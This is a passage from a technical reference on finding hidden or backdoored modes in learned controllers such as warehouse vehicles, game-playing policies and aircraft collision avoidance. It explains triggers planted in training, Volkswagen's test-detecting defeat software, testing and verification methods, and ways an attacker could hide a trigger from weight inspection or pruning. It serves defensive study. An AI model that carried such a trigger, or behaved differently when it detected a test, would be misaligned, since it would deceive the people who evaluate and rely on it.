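\pi^{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{S}^{\text{triggered}}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *s* is the current state, which includes whether the trigger has occurred. The policy behaves badly only in states where it has. A trigger can be a pattern in a single image or a sequence of events over tens or hundreds of time steps. In a two-player game, an opponent can produce the sequence through its own moves, without altering the victim's software.

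Ordinary tests visit only the normal states, so their scores contain no information about $\pi^{\text{fail}}$. Repeating them does not help, because the attacker chose a trigger they lack. Even if a test included the trigger by chance, its effect would probably be lost in the average. Yu and colleagues tested a backdoored policy on the Atari game Breakout, where it averaged 445 points without the trigger and 33 with it. One triggered game in 1,000 would lower the average by about 0.4 points. If the reported spread of 125 points describes individual games, the average over 1,000 games is uncertain by about 4 points.

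Their results for undefended policies show how large the hidden effect can be:

| Task | Measure | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Average score | 445 | 33 |
| Space Invaders | Average score | 722 | 114 |
| Seaquest | Average score | 1,663 | 141 |
| Sumo between simulated humanoids | Win rate | 33% | 16% |
| Team task, QMIX algorithm | Win rate | 99% | 22% |
| Team task, COMA algorithm | Win rate | 95% | 36% |

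Chen and colleagues report that their defence raised a backdoored humanoid's win rate from 35 to 53 per cent. All these results come from games and simulators, with backdoors that researchers planted for the test, so they do not measure how often real suppliers plant backdoors.

The drop in score is also a poor guide to physical danger. These attacks aimed to make the policy lose, but a backdoor that delayed the warehouse vehicle's brakes by half a second might hardly change its average reward. Yu and colleagues warn that reward can look normal while a backdoor is active.

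### How accidental and planted conditions differ

| | Accidental condition | Planted condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A correlation in the training data | Someone with control over training |
| Sharpness | Gradual or sudden | Designed to switch reliably |
| Rarity | From every stop to a rare combination | Can stay dormant until someone supplies the trigger |
| Repeatability | May change when engineers retrain with another seed | May survive further training |
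| Who could know | The developer could suspect it from the data | The attacker knows the trigger; the buyer does not |

A sharp guard does not prove sabotage, because accidental conditions can also be sharp. Removing the cones took PlanT from a perfect score to zero. Other accidental conditions are gradual. In the *Fail2Drive* tests, two models were more likely to yield to deer and zebras, whose upright build resembles a person's, than to pigs or crocodiles. Planted conditions may not be perfectly clean. Yu and colleagues found small shifts in the action probabilities of backdoored policies even without the trigger, and their run-time detector relies on those shifts.

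The rarer a condition is, the more ordinary test trips it takes to find. If an accidental condition affects one trip in 10,000, then 1,000 test trips have about a 10 per cent chance of encountering it, and 30,000 have a 95 per cent chance. Ordinary trips can't reveal a trigger that never occurs on them, so some defenders search for triggers deliberately.

Retraining can change an accidental condition without anyone noticing. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with the same design and data but different random seeds. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no threat. An accurate manual for the first network could therefore be wrong about the second. Planted conditions can be more persistent. When Yu and colleagues tried retraining as a defence, the Breakout score with the trigger present rose from 33 to 309, still well below the normal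 445.

A developer may be able to foresee an accidental condition. Before training, anyone could count how few stationary frames in a log end with the throttle applied, and the inertia problem has been in the literature since 2019. Finding the exact guard still takes experiments. An attacker who plants a condition knows the guard in advance and has a reason to keep it out of the documents. If the attacker is one employee, the supplier's other staff may know as little about it as the buyer does.

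### Undocumented mode or poor generalisation

It is debatable whether an accidental condition should count as an undocumented mode. Every trained network fails somewhere, and if each failure were a mode, no specification could list them all. Some networks also have no response to suppress. When Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the lane with unfamiliar obstacles, the four strongest models scored between 11 and 23. It seems more likely that these models had never learned to avoid obstacles in general than that something suppressed their avoidance.

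However, the definition of an undocumented mode depends on what the specification leaves out, not on anyone's intention. A vehicle that freezes at a junction causes its operator the same problem whether or not the cause was accidental. Engineers who label inertia "poor generalisation" may also choose the wrong remedy by collecting more data. In Codevilla's experiments, more data of the same kind made inertia more common. The TransFuser engineers in effect treated inertia as a mode, since they wrote one rule to detect it and another to end it.

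A workable compromise is to call a learned condition a mode if engineers can state it, can switch the response on and off by changing it alone, and would expect to meet it in ordinary operation. PlanT's dependence on cones qualifies because real roadworks sometimes lack them. Inertia qualifies if the same network, given the same clear road, applies the throttle when the car is rolling but not when it is stationary. The failures with unfamiliar obstacles do not qualify because no single condition accounts for them.

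Two other cases do not fully qualify as modes. Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the road with a large wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, and the four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero. The failure is sharp and repeatable, but few drivers will meet such a wall. The irrelevant objects that influence SparseDrive are common, but Guo and colleagues measured their influence one frame at a time. To show a mode, they would need to find a recurring condition, such as a parked van on one side of the road that shifts the planned path in scene after scene.

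## Finding hidden modes by testing

Ordinary test trips seldom meet a rare guard condition. Suppose that a guard holds on a fraction *p* of trips and that the trips are independent. The probability that *n* trips all miss it is

$$
(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}
$$

Testers need about 3/*p* independent trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a rare mode at least once, where *p* is the probability that it appears in any one trial. If a warehouse vehicle delays its brake command on one trip in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trips. A fleet that makes 2,000 trips a day would take 15 days.

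### Why meeting the guard is not enough

That calculation assumes that the vehicle has to brake whenever the guard holds. Suppose instead that one trip in 10,000 combines a heavy load and a wet floor, whether or not anything is in the way. On a clear path the network proposes no braking, so the mode replaces zero with zero and the vehicle behaves exactly as it would without the mode. Testers get evidence about the mode only if an obstacle also appears.

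Even then they may miss the delay. The vehicle travels an extra metre before it slows, but it still stops in time if the obstacle is far enough away, so it passes a pass-or-fail test. The table assumes that an obstacle appears by chance on one trip in 100, and that one obstacle in five is close enough for the extra metre to cause a collision.

| What has to happen on a trip with a heavy load and a wet floor | Frequency | Trips for a 95% chance | Time for the fleet |
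|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more, because testers place an obstacle on every trip and time the braking | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 days |
| An obstacle appears by chance, and testers time the braking | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4 years |
| An obstacle appears by chance, close enough to cause a collision | 1 in 5 million | 15 million | 21 years |

If 30,000 independent trips with obstacles include no late stops, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the delay affects fewer than one trip in 10,000. A single late stop may look like a glitch, and if the delay affects one trip in 10,000, testers would need about 63,000 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing three. Real trips are also seldom independent. Floors stay wet for hours, so 30,000 trips in a dry month may include no wet floors.

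Testers can improve on these numbers by choosing the trips:

| Method | What testers supply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial testing | A list of conditions and their possible values | A short set of tests that covers every small combination |
| Falsification | A simulator and a formal requirement | A scenario that violates the requirement, if the search finds one |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator, a definition of failure and the probabilities of disturbances | The most likely failure that the search can find |
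| Differential testing | Two versions of a system and a set of scenarios | The scenarios in which their commands differ |

### Covering combinations

Suppose testers list ten conditions, each either on or off, including a heavy load and a wet floor. Trying every combination takes 1,024 tests, but six are enough to cover every pair of conditions. The testers switch everything off in the first test, then switch each condition on in three of the other five, using a different set of three for each condition. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, and any two of these sets share at least one test. A heavy load and a wet floor therefore occur together in at least one test, and the delay appears there if every test includes an obstacle.

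If the obstacle is one of the ten conditions, the delay depends on three of them, so the six tests may miss the delay. Covering every group of three conditions takes 12 tests.

*TestifAI* (2026), which applies the idea to deep learning systems, calls such a set of tests a covering array. It points out that the method assumes most failures involve only a few interacting factors. This assumption is more plausible for accidental modes than for planted ones, because an attacker can make a mode depend on as many conditions as the network can learn.

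Covering arrays also miss any condition not on the list. If the delay begins at 900 kilograms and the testers used 600 as their heavy load, no test will reveal it. A list of conditions doesn't specify their order, so even a complete array can miss a mode that depends on history.

### Searching for a violation

For falsification, testers write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "within 0.3 seconds". Software then gives each simulated run a robustness score, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. The size of the score shows by how much the run meets or violates the requirement. *RTAMT* (2025) describes software monitors that compute these scores for robots and other physical systems.

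Take the requirement that the warehouse vehicle always stays at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle. If $d_t$ is the distance at time *t*, the score is the smallest margin during the run:

$$
\rho = \min_t \,(d_t - 0.5)
$$

In the next table, a box comes into view 3.5 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the vehicle at 2 m/s² on a dry floor or 1 m/s² on a wet one.

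| Conditions | Distance needed to stop (m) | Remaining gap (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, any load | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Wet floor, light load | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Wet floor, heavy load | 3.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The search simulates some conditions, compares their scores and tries more conditions like those that scored lowest. Here wet floors score lower, so the search tries more of them and then only has to vary the load. This is a lucky case, because water makes stopping harder even without the hidden mode. If the guard were a pallet label ending in 7, the score would stay flat until the search happened to try one, and falsification would do no better than random testing.

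The requirement matters as much as the search. With the box at 4 metres, the delayed vehicle scores 0.1 and passes. A better requirement for finding this mode is that braking reaches 30 per cent within 0.3 seconds of the box coming into view. In the log of the fallen box at the start of this reference, the executed braking stayed at zero during that time, scoring −30, while the network's proposals reached 50 per cent, scoring 20. This requirement exposes the delay at any distance, but only testers who thought of a delay would write it.

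Tool developers compare falsifiers in an annual competition, ARCH-COMP. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes its rules, which give each tool ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. If a guard holds in one of every 10,000 random simulations, a run of 1,500 has only a 14 per cent chance of triggering it, so a falsifier needs the score to guide its search. The paper's method builds each input signal from evenly spaced points joined by smooth curves. This reduces the number of signals to search but can exclude a brief flicker between two points, and the guard could require such a flicker.

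A falsification tool that needs few simulations can still miss failures that another tool finds. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compared tools using the 2024 competition results. FREAK needed very few simulations where it succeeded, but it could not falsify two benchmarks, F16 and AFC33, that DTFAL did. Running two different falsifiers therefore gives better evidence than running one for longer, although neither approach can find a mode that breaks no stated requirement.

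### Looking for the most likely failure

A falsifier may return a scenario so improbable that engineers dismiss it. Adaptive stress testing also takes probability into account. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method as a reinforcement learning problem in which an adversarial agent chooses disturbances one step at a time. The simulator updates the system and reports whether it has failed. The reward favours failures caused by likely disturbances. Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision. The agent needs no access to the system's internals, so the method works on both learned and conventional controllers.

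Suppose that heavy loads, wet floors and obstacles each occur independently on one trip in 100. A collision caused by the hidden delay requires all three, which occur together on one trip in a million. If worn brakes occur on one trip in 1,000 and also cause a collision whenever there is an obstacle, that failure is ten times as likely. The agent may keep returning the brake failure, and testers would have to repair the brakes in the simulator and search again to find the delay.

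The testers also set the probabilities. If they assign a condition zero probability, the agent never tries it. The search gives the lowest priority to improbable conditions, including any that an attacker has chosen as a trigger.

### Comparing two versions

Engineers can use differential testing without a requirement that defines correct behavior. They give two versions of a system the same inputs and compare the commands each version produces. Uber's ATG did something similar when it replayed the Tempe crash data through later software.

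Engineers can check the code around a network by comparing the network's output with the complete controller's. In the fallen-box log, this comparison reveals the delay even if nobody has written a rule about how fast the vehicle should brake.

Replaying recorded sensor data makes the first difference in commands easy to find, but the recording does not change in response to the new commands, so it does not show whether the vehicle would have hit the box. A simulator does, but once the two simulated vehicles have moved apart, their sensors pick up different scenes and their commands are no longer comparable. It makes sense to replay the recordings first and then simulate the cases in which the commands differed.

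To test for a delay encoded in the network's weights, engineers can keep the network fixed and change the scene, as in the paired routes of *Fail2Drive*. They have to guess which condition affects the delay, although a covering array can help them choose which ones to test.

Comparing an old network with a new one may also miss a delay that both learned from the same log of delayed brake commands. And retraining causes many differences that have nothing to do with hidden modes. For example, two networks trained by Codevilla and colleagues differed only in their random seed but made different kinds of mistakes.

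### Plan2Cleanse

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues search for backdoor triggers with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that explores sequences of moves and spends more effort on promising ones. In a two-player game, the search controls the opponent. At each point it either tries a random new move or picks one close to the most damaging move so far. It simulates what follows and scores the sequence of moves by the reward that the policy loses:

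$$
Q(a_{1:T}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}(-r_t)\right]
$$

Here $a_{1:T}$ is the opponent's sequence of *T* moves, $r_t$ is the policy's reward at step *t*, and *γ* is the discount on later steps. The search scores each branch by its most damaging continuation, not the average, so harmless continuations do not hide a harmful one. The software then replays the best candidates to confirm that they reliably cause a failure.

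Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" racing an opponent to a goal, and on a controller for a simulated mobile phone network. For each environment, they trained ten backdoored policies on 2,000 normal episodes and 500 poisoned ones. They ran each search from 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. A trigger counted as valid if it made a humanoid fall over, caused an unusually large loss of reward for an ant, or cut off another user's stable connection in the phone network.

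The table shows the percentage of seeds that found at least one valid trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second policy to look for triggers. The phone network results are split into three groups by how readily the backdoor responded to its trigger.

| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
| Humanoid | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
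| Phone network, responsive backdoor | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Phone network, moderately responsive | 2.0 | 48.4 | 90.6 |
| Phone network, barely responsive | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

The search reported no triggers in policies without a backdoor. For the humanoids, it needed an average of 46 simulation steps per trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. For the ant, random moves alone found a trigger from more than half the seeds, so the humanoid and phone network results are stronger evidence that guidance helps with rare triggers.

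Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers, and suggest repeating it with several seeds. Three seeds would find a trigger 98 per cent of the time if each had an independent 73.5 per cent chance of success. But 73.5 per cent is an average over several policies, and extra seeds would rarely help with a policy whose trigger the search almost always misses.

The search also needs a score that changes in response to the trigger, and a short braking delay may not change the reward. The method lets testers define failure differently, so they could use the robustness score for late braking instead. Even then, the score would give the search little guidance if a sequence had no effect until its last step, which is the same reason a falsifier fails with a pallet label.

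For Atari games, the method is more limited. It blanks out one of 49 squares of the screen at a time and checks whether the policy's action changes. Across four trigger shapes, it identified the right square in 70 to 94 per cent of the usable frames. Each shape had only 15 to 64 usable frames, and some of the images already contained the trigger. The method can therefore locate a patch that testers have recorded without noticing, but not one that is absent from their recordings.

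### Volkswagen's emissions software

All these methods assume that a system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The software in Volkswagen's diesel engines violated this assumption by detecting the official emissions test and using the full emission controls only while the test seemed to be running. That software was conventional code with rules and thresholds that engineers had set, not a learned controller.

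Regulators tested cars on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Each test followed a published speed profile. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, instead put portable instruments on three cars and drove them on five routes in California. They measured nitrogen oxides (NOx) and compared them with the US standard:

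| Car | NOx on the road | NOx on the rollers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the standard | Below the standard |
| B | 5 to 20 times the standard | Below the standard |
| C | At or below the standard, but about 10 times on hilly roads | Not tested |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars with the worst emissions as Volkswagens. The researchers checked both cars' engine computers and found no fault codes. Cold engines did not explain the emissions either, since the road tests began with warm engines. The comparison was in effect a differential test of the same car in two settings.

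Whether a road test revealed the high emissions depended on the road. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, car B averaged 0.26 grams of NOx per kilometre, six times the standard and 16 times its result on the rollers. But it met the standard on flat stretches with cruise control at 120 km/h, so researchers who tested only there would have passed it.

The measurements showed the excess emissions but not what triggered them. On 18 September 2015, 16 months after the study, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that, according to EPA, the company admitted installing the software in nearly half a million diesel vehicles. EPA's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists steering wheel position,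 speed, engine running time and air pressure among the software's inputs.

Contag, Li and colleagues found the exact guard in firmware, the software stored in the engine computer. For *How They Did It*, they obtained firmware and technical documents mostly from car-tuning sites and Volkswagen's portal for repair shops. When the engine started, the software treated the car as under test if temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits. It then checked for signs of real driving. From 2007 it compared the distance driven with the time elapsed, using pairs of curves that enclosed known test cycles. Once the car had gone outside every pair, the software switched to its dirtier settings. Some versions from December 2014 also checked the steering wheel's angle. For three of their ten profiles, holding the wheel more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second counted as real driving.

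The supplier, Bosch, had documented this logic for its carmaker customers, including Volkswagen, as a "customer-specific acoustic condition", but the regulators had no documentation of it.

Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to look for the same logic in other firmware. It searched for pairs of curves that set upper and lower limits on distance at a given time, and compared them with the published test cycles. It successfully analysed 924 firmware images, averaging less than two minutes each, and found the logic in 406. At least one profile was active in 333 of those.

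The program could not find a different kind of trigger, a timer in a Fiat 500X. The car's software cleaned its NOx catalyst less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test. The researchers found the timer by reading the technical documents and examining the firmware. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels could detect a test. In principle, a longer test on the same rollers would have exposed the change without access to the code.

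### Testing learned controllers outside the usual test

Any regular feature of a test can become a guard condition, and in a learned controller this can happen without anyone intending it. If engineers keep adjusting a network until it passes the same simulated scenes, the network may come to rely on details that occur only in those scenes. Testing can also miss a mode that depends on water if the track is always dry, or one that depends on running time if every test begins with a restart.

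EPA responded to the Volkswagen case by adding evaluations to its confirmatory testing, according to a letter to manufacturers reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). For a learned controller, testers could vary the tests' length, order and starting conditions and withhold some scenarios from the developer. They could also repeat simulated scenarios on the real machine and compare the controller's commands in the two settings.

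Firmware analysis works less well on learned controllers. A similar program could search the code around a network for timers and thresholds, but a condition learned in the weights may not resemble any rule the program can detect. To find such conditions, engineers would need proof methods or ways to inspect the network itself.

Road measurement also worked in the Volkswagen case for two reasons that don't apply to the warehouse vehicle. The dirtier settings were active for most normal driving, so *p* was close to 1 and three cars were enough. An engine also produces exhaust whenever it runs, so almost every kilometre was a challenge. The warehouse vehicle's guard is rarely satisfied, and testers learn nothing about its brakes until something is in the way. Even with better instruments, they would wait years for ordinary trips to reveal the mode. They would do better to load the vehicle heavily,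 wet the floor and put a soft dummy in its path.

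## Finding hidden modes by proof and by inspecting the network

Testing the vehicle with a heavy load on a wet floor reveals the delay, but testers will try that combination only if they already suspect it. A formal proof covers every load and floor condition in a stated range, including combinations nobody thought to try. Where engineers can't state the requirement precisely enough to prove it, they can look for signs of a hidden condition in the network's weights and internal signals.

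### Bounding a network's output

Suppose that a small network sets the warehouse vehicle's brakes when a box is ahead. Its only input is the wetness of the floor, *w*, from 0 (dry) to 1 (soaked). It has two neurons, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

$$
h_1 = \max(0,\, w), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, w - 0.5), \qquad y = 50 + 30h_1 - 60h_2
$$

The output *y* is the braking in per cent, and engineers want to prove that it is at least 30 on every floor.

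A verifier starts from the range of the input and works out the range of each neuron in turn. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5, so the output lies between 20 and 80. The lower limit is under 30, but the network never brakes that weakly. The verifier has combined the lowest value of $h_1$, which occurs on a dry floor, with the highest value of $h_2$, which occurs on a soaked one. To tighten the bounds, it splits the input range and repeats the calculation for each half, which is called branching:

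| Wetness | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bounds on braking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 20 to 80 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 50 to 65 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 35 to 80 |

Both halves stay above 30, which completes the proof. (The true range is 50 to 65.) The best verifiers also track how each neuron depends on the input and branch on whether a neuron is on or off. For example, when $h_2$ is on, the output is exactly $80 - 30w$. However, *n* such neurons can produce up to $2^n$ cases.

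Now add the load, *l*, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and a third neuron that suppresses braking:

$$
h_3 = \max(0,\, l + w - 1.98), \qquad y = 50 + 30h_1 - 60h_2 - 5000h_3
$$

With a full load on a soaked floor, the output is −50, so the vehicle does not brake. If every load and wetness were equally likely, braking would fall below 30 per cent on about one trip in 8,000, and testers would need about 24,000 random trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A verifier doesn't rely on random trips. However finely it splits the range, the bounds near full load and full wetness stay below 30, and testing that corner gives a counterexample. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), a European Space Agency project page, gives a similar reason for bounding spacecraft trajectories mathematically, which is that random simulation leaves the inputs between its samples untested.

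### What current verifiers can handle

Tool developers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. A tool solves a task if, within the time limit, it proves that the network meets the requirement or finds a valid counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Tasks solved by the best tool |
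|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 per cent. Participants chose those tasks by vote, so this figure does not measure success on networks in general. The tool solved 63 per cent of the tasks on a set of image classifiers picked to be hard.

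Parameter count is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks vary only one pixel. In another set of tasks, the verifier checks whether an indoor robot's camera still recognises an object after tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof about such a small movement gives almost no information about a hidden mode elsewhere in the input range.

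Cameras also make the range hard to state, because no simple limits on 3,072 pixel values describe "a wet floor". One solution is to attach a second network that generates the image from a few numbers. In the competition's vehicle images, one number sets the distance to the vehicle and four vary the surroundings, so the verifier needs to cover only five inputs. The proof applies only to images the second network can generate, which may not include the glare of a real wet floor.

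Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Rounding can also make the same network give slightly different outputs in different software. It would be sensible to run two verifiers and to repeat the proof on the exact version of the network that the vehicle runs.

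### From the network to the moving vehicle

A proof that a network always brakes by at least 30 per cent does not show that the vehicle will stop in time. Several teams verified properties of networks for ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, without modelling how the aircraft move. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that other researchers later found flight paths on which such networks led to near mid-air collisions.

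Closed-loop verification covers the controller and the machine together. The verifier starts with a range of positions and speeds, bounds the network's commands, uses a model of the machine to bound its next positions and speeds, and repeats. The bounds loosen with each step. If the two-neuron network brakes at 50 to 65 per cent of 2 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s slows to between 0.7 and 1.0 m/s after one second. With the verifier's looser limits of 35 and 80 per cent, the range is 0.4 to 1.3 m/s, three times as wide. Each further step starts from a range that is already too wide, until the bounds include collisions that could never happen.

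For this reason, most closed-loop proofs cover only a few seconds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for tools that produce such proofs. One task is to prove that a car with a learned cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. The tool CORA proved this in 3.2 seconds. It failed to prove that a spacecraft would respect a speed limit for 40 seconds, because its bounds grew too large even though the simulated flights looked stable.

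Training a network on ranges of states instead of single points can make it much easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to prove that a robot with a conventionally trained network would avoid an obstacle and reach its goal, but only 2.3 seconds for a network trained on ranges.

### VerSAILLE and airborne collision avoidance

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's method, VerSAILLE, gives guarantees without a time limit because it does not follow the machine's path step by step. Engineers first prove that a machine stays safe indefinitely if its controller always picks from a set of permitted actions. The proof also identifies an invariant, a set of states that the machine never leaves while its controller obeys this rule. A verifier then checks that the network *g* picks a permitted action in every state *x* of the invariant:

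$$
\text{Invariant}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Permitted}(x,\, g(x))
$$

For the warehouse vehicle, the invariant would be that it can still stop before the box. Full braking would always be permitted, and a weaker command would be permitted only if the vehicle could still stop before the box after following that command for the next tenth of a second. A shield applies the same rule while the vehicle is driving, but VerSAILLE checks it for every state in advance. If a network fails the check, engineers can retrain it or put a safety filter behind it.

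The condition involves the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. The researchers therefore approximate the curves with straight segments, run an ordinary verifier, and check each suspected counterexample against the exact condition.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to neural networks for the vertical part of ACAS X, which tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six layers of 45 neurons. The researchers used a laptop processor to check eight of these networks for every encounter with an aircraft in level flight that involved a height difference of up to 8,000 feet, a vertical speed of up to 100 feet per second, and between 6 and 40 seconds until the aircraft meet.

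| Previous advisory (feet per minute) | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | | |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | | |
| Descend at 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 2 |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 5 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 58 |
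| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 22 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 83 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 32 |

In one counterexample, the system's first instruction to the pilot is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then reverses the instruction to a descent at that rate, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The fault is in the learned component, and nothing suggests that anyone planted it.

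The counterexample regions are unusually useful for documenting a hidden condition because together they describe exactly where, within the range checked, the network can give unsafe advice. Each region is defined by linear limits on height, vertical speed and time, and the network behaves as a linear function inside it. There are 49,428 regions, too many for a pilot to use in a manual, but onboard software could check whether the aircraft was in one of them.

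The method doesn't yet scale to large networks. The networks in this study had 270 neurons each, the most the researchers had verified. They note that tools for checking small changes around one input sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of neurons, but cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

### What a proof leaves out

The two safe results hold only for the range of inputs checked. A partial search that also included climbing and descending aircraft found counterexamples for both networks that had passed. An engineer who knew only that the "do not climb" network was "proven safe" would be badly misled.

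The requirement also did not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no action is necessary. Teuber and colleagues state this exclusion openly and followed earlier work in making it. But it means the proof would not detect a network that suppressed a warning by wrongly giving this advisory, which is the failure an investigator of suppression modes would most want to find.

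The warehouse vehicle could pass a proof in similar ways. Suppose engineers prove that its network commands enough braking on every floor and with every load up to 600 kilograms. The proof would still be correct if the network suppressed braking only above 900 kilograms. A proof about the network alone also can't reveal a delay in the code between the network and the brakes, whatever loads it covers.

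To find that delay, engineers would have to include the code and a timer for the half-second in their model. The box comes into view 3 metres away, and a vehicle on a wet floor needs 2.4 metres to stop without the delay and 3.4 metres with it. A verifier would then report a collision when the vehicle carries a heavy load, even if no test had combined these conditions.

### The unchallenged controller

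A proof can also cover the whole vehicle and still provide no evidence about its controller. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows this for an automated car that must stop for stationary obstacles. One controller, which could be any algorithm, including a learned one, requests an acceleration. A safety controller, which is a fixed rule and not a learned network, overrides the request if it is unsafe.

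The safety controller contains a mistake. It accepts a request if the car could accelerate as hard as possible until the next decision without reaching the obstacle:

$$
d \ge vT + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}T^2
$$

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *T* the time between decisions and $a_{\max}$ the highest acceleration. The rule leaves no room to brake afterwards. The correct rule adds $(v + a_{\max}T)^2/2b$ to the right-hand side, where *b* is the braking rate.

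The researchers then assumed that obstacles are always at least a stopping distance away, and that the first controller never requests an acceleration that would use up more than that distance before the next decision. Both assumptions sound reasonable, and together they ensure that the car can't reach the obstacle between decisions, whatever the safety controller does. A theorem prover therefore accepted the proof that the car was safe, even though the safety controller was faulty. Selvaraj and colleagues call such a safety controller unchallenged.

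Their check is to remove the controller from the model and try the proof again. If the proof still works, it is not evidence that the controller is safe. To pass the check, engineers have to find at least one situation in which the system would leave its invariant without the controller. Checking that the model allows at least one safe run is more common, but it doesn't detect the problem, because an over-constrained model can have many safe runs.

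The same faulty controller can pass a proof for another reason. Suppose the car is stationary, 1 metre from an obstacle, and decides once a second. It requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s², and the faulty rule accepts because even the maximum of 2 m/s² would move the car only 1 metre before the next decision. A second later the car is moving at 1.8 m/s with 0.1 metres left, but it needs 0.54 metres to stop when braking at 3 m/s². The model excludes this case because it assumes again at every decision that obstacles are at least a stopping distance away, which in effect moves the obstacle back. Removing the safety controller would break this proof, so the first check would miss the error. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore also require that the model allow the obstacle to stay where it is from every state in the invariant.

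Both errors could easily occur in the warehouse. Suppose engineers model the vehicle with a safety filter that always brakes fully in time, and prove that the vehicle never hits a box. The proof would still hold if they replaced the network with one that never brakes. It is valid evidence about the vehicle as long as the filter stays the same, but it would not justify removing the filter or shortening its braking distance. The other error occurs if the model assumes at every step that the box is beyond the current stopping distance, because it then describes a box that retreats from the vehicle.

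### Looking inside the network

Even a sound proof requires someone to state what the controller should do. Inspection starts from the network instead. The three-neuron example shows what each method can find.

The simplest approach is to look for unusual weights. The −5,000 attached to the third neuron stands out next to weights of 30 and −60. But an attacker could instead pass the signal through three extra layers that each multiply it by about 17, which has nearly the same effect without any large weight.

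Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. If every load and wetness is equally likely, the third neuron is active on only one trip in 5,000. Deleting it would remove the suppression and leave the other trips unchanged. But pruning could also delete a neuron that brakes for a rare but real emergency, because that neuron would be just as inactive. Pruning can also fail if an attacker builds the hidden behaviour from neurons that are active on ordinary inputs.

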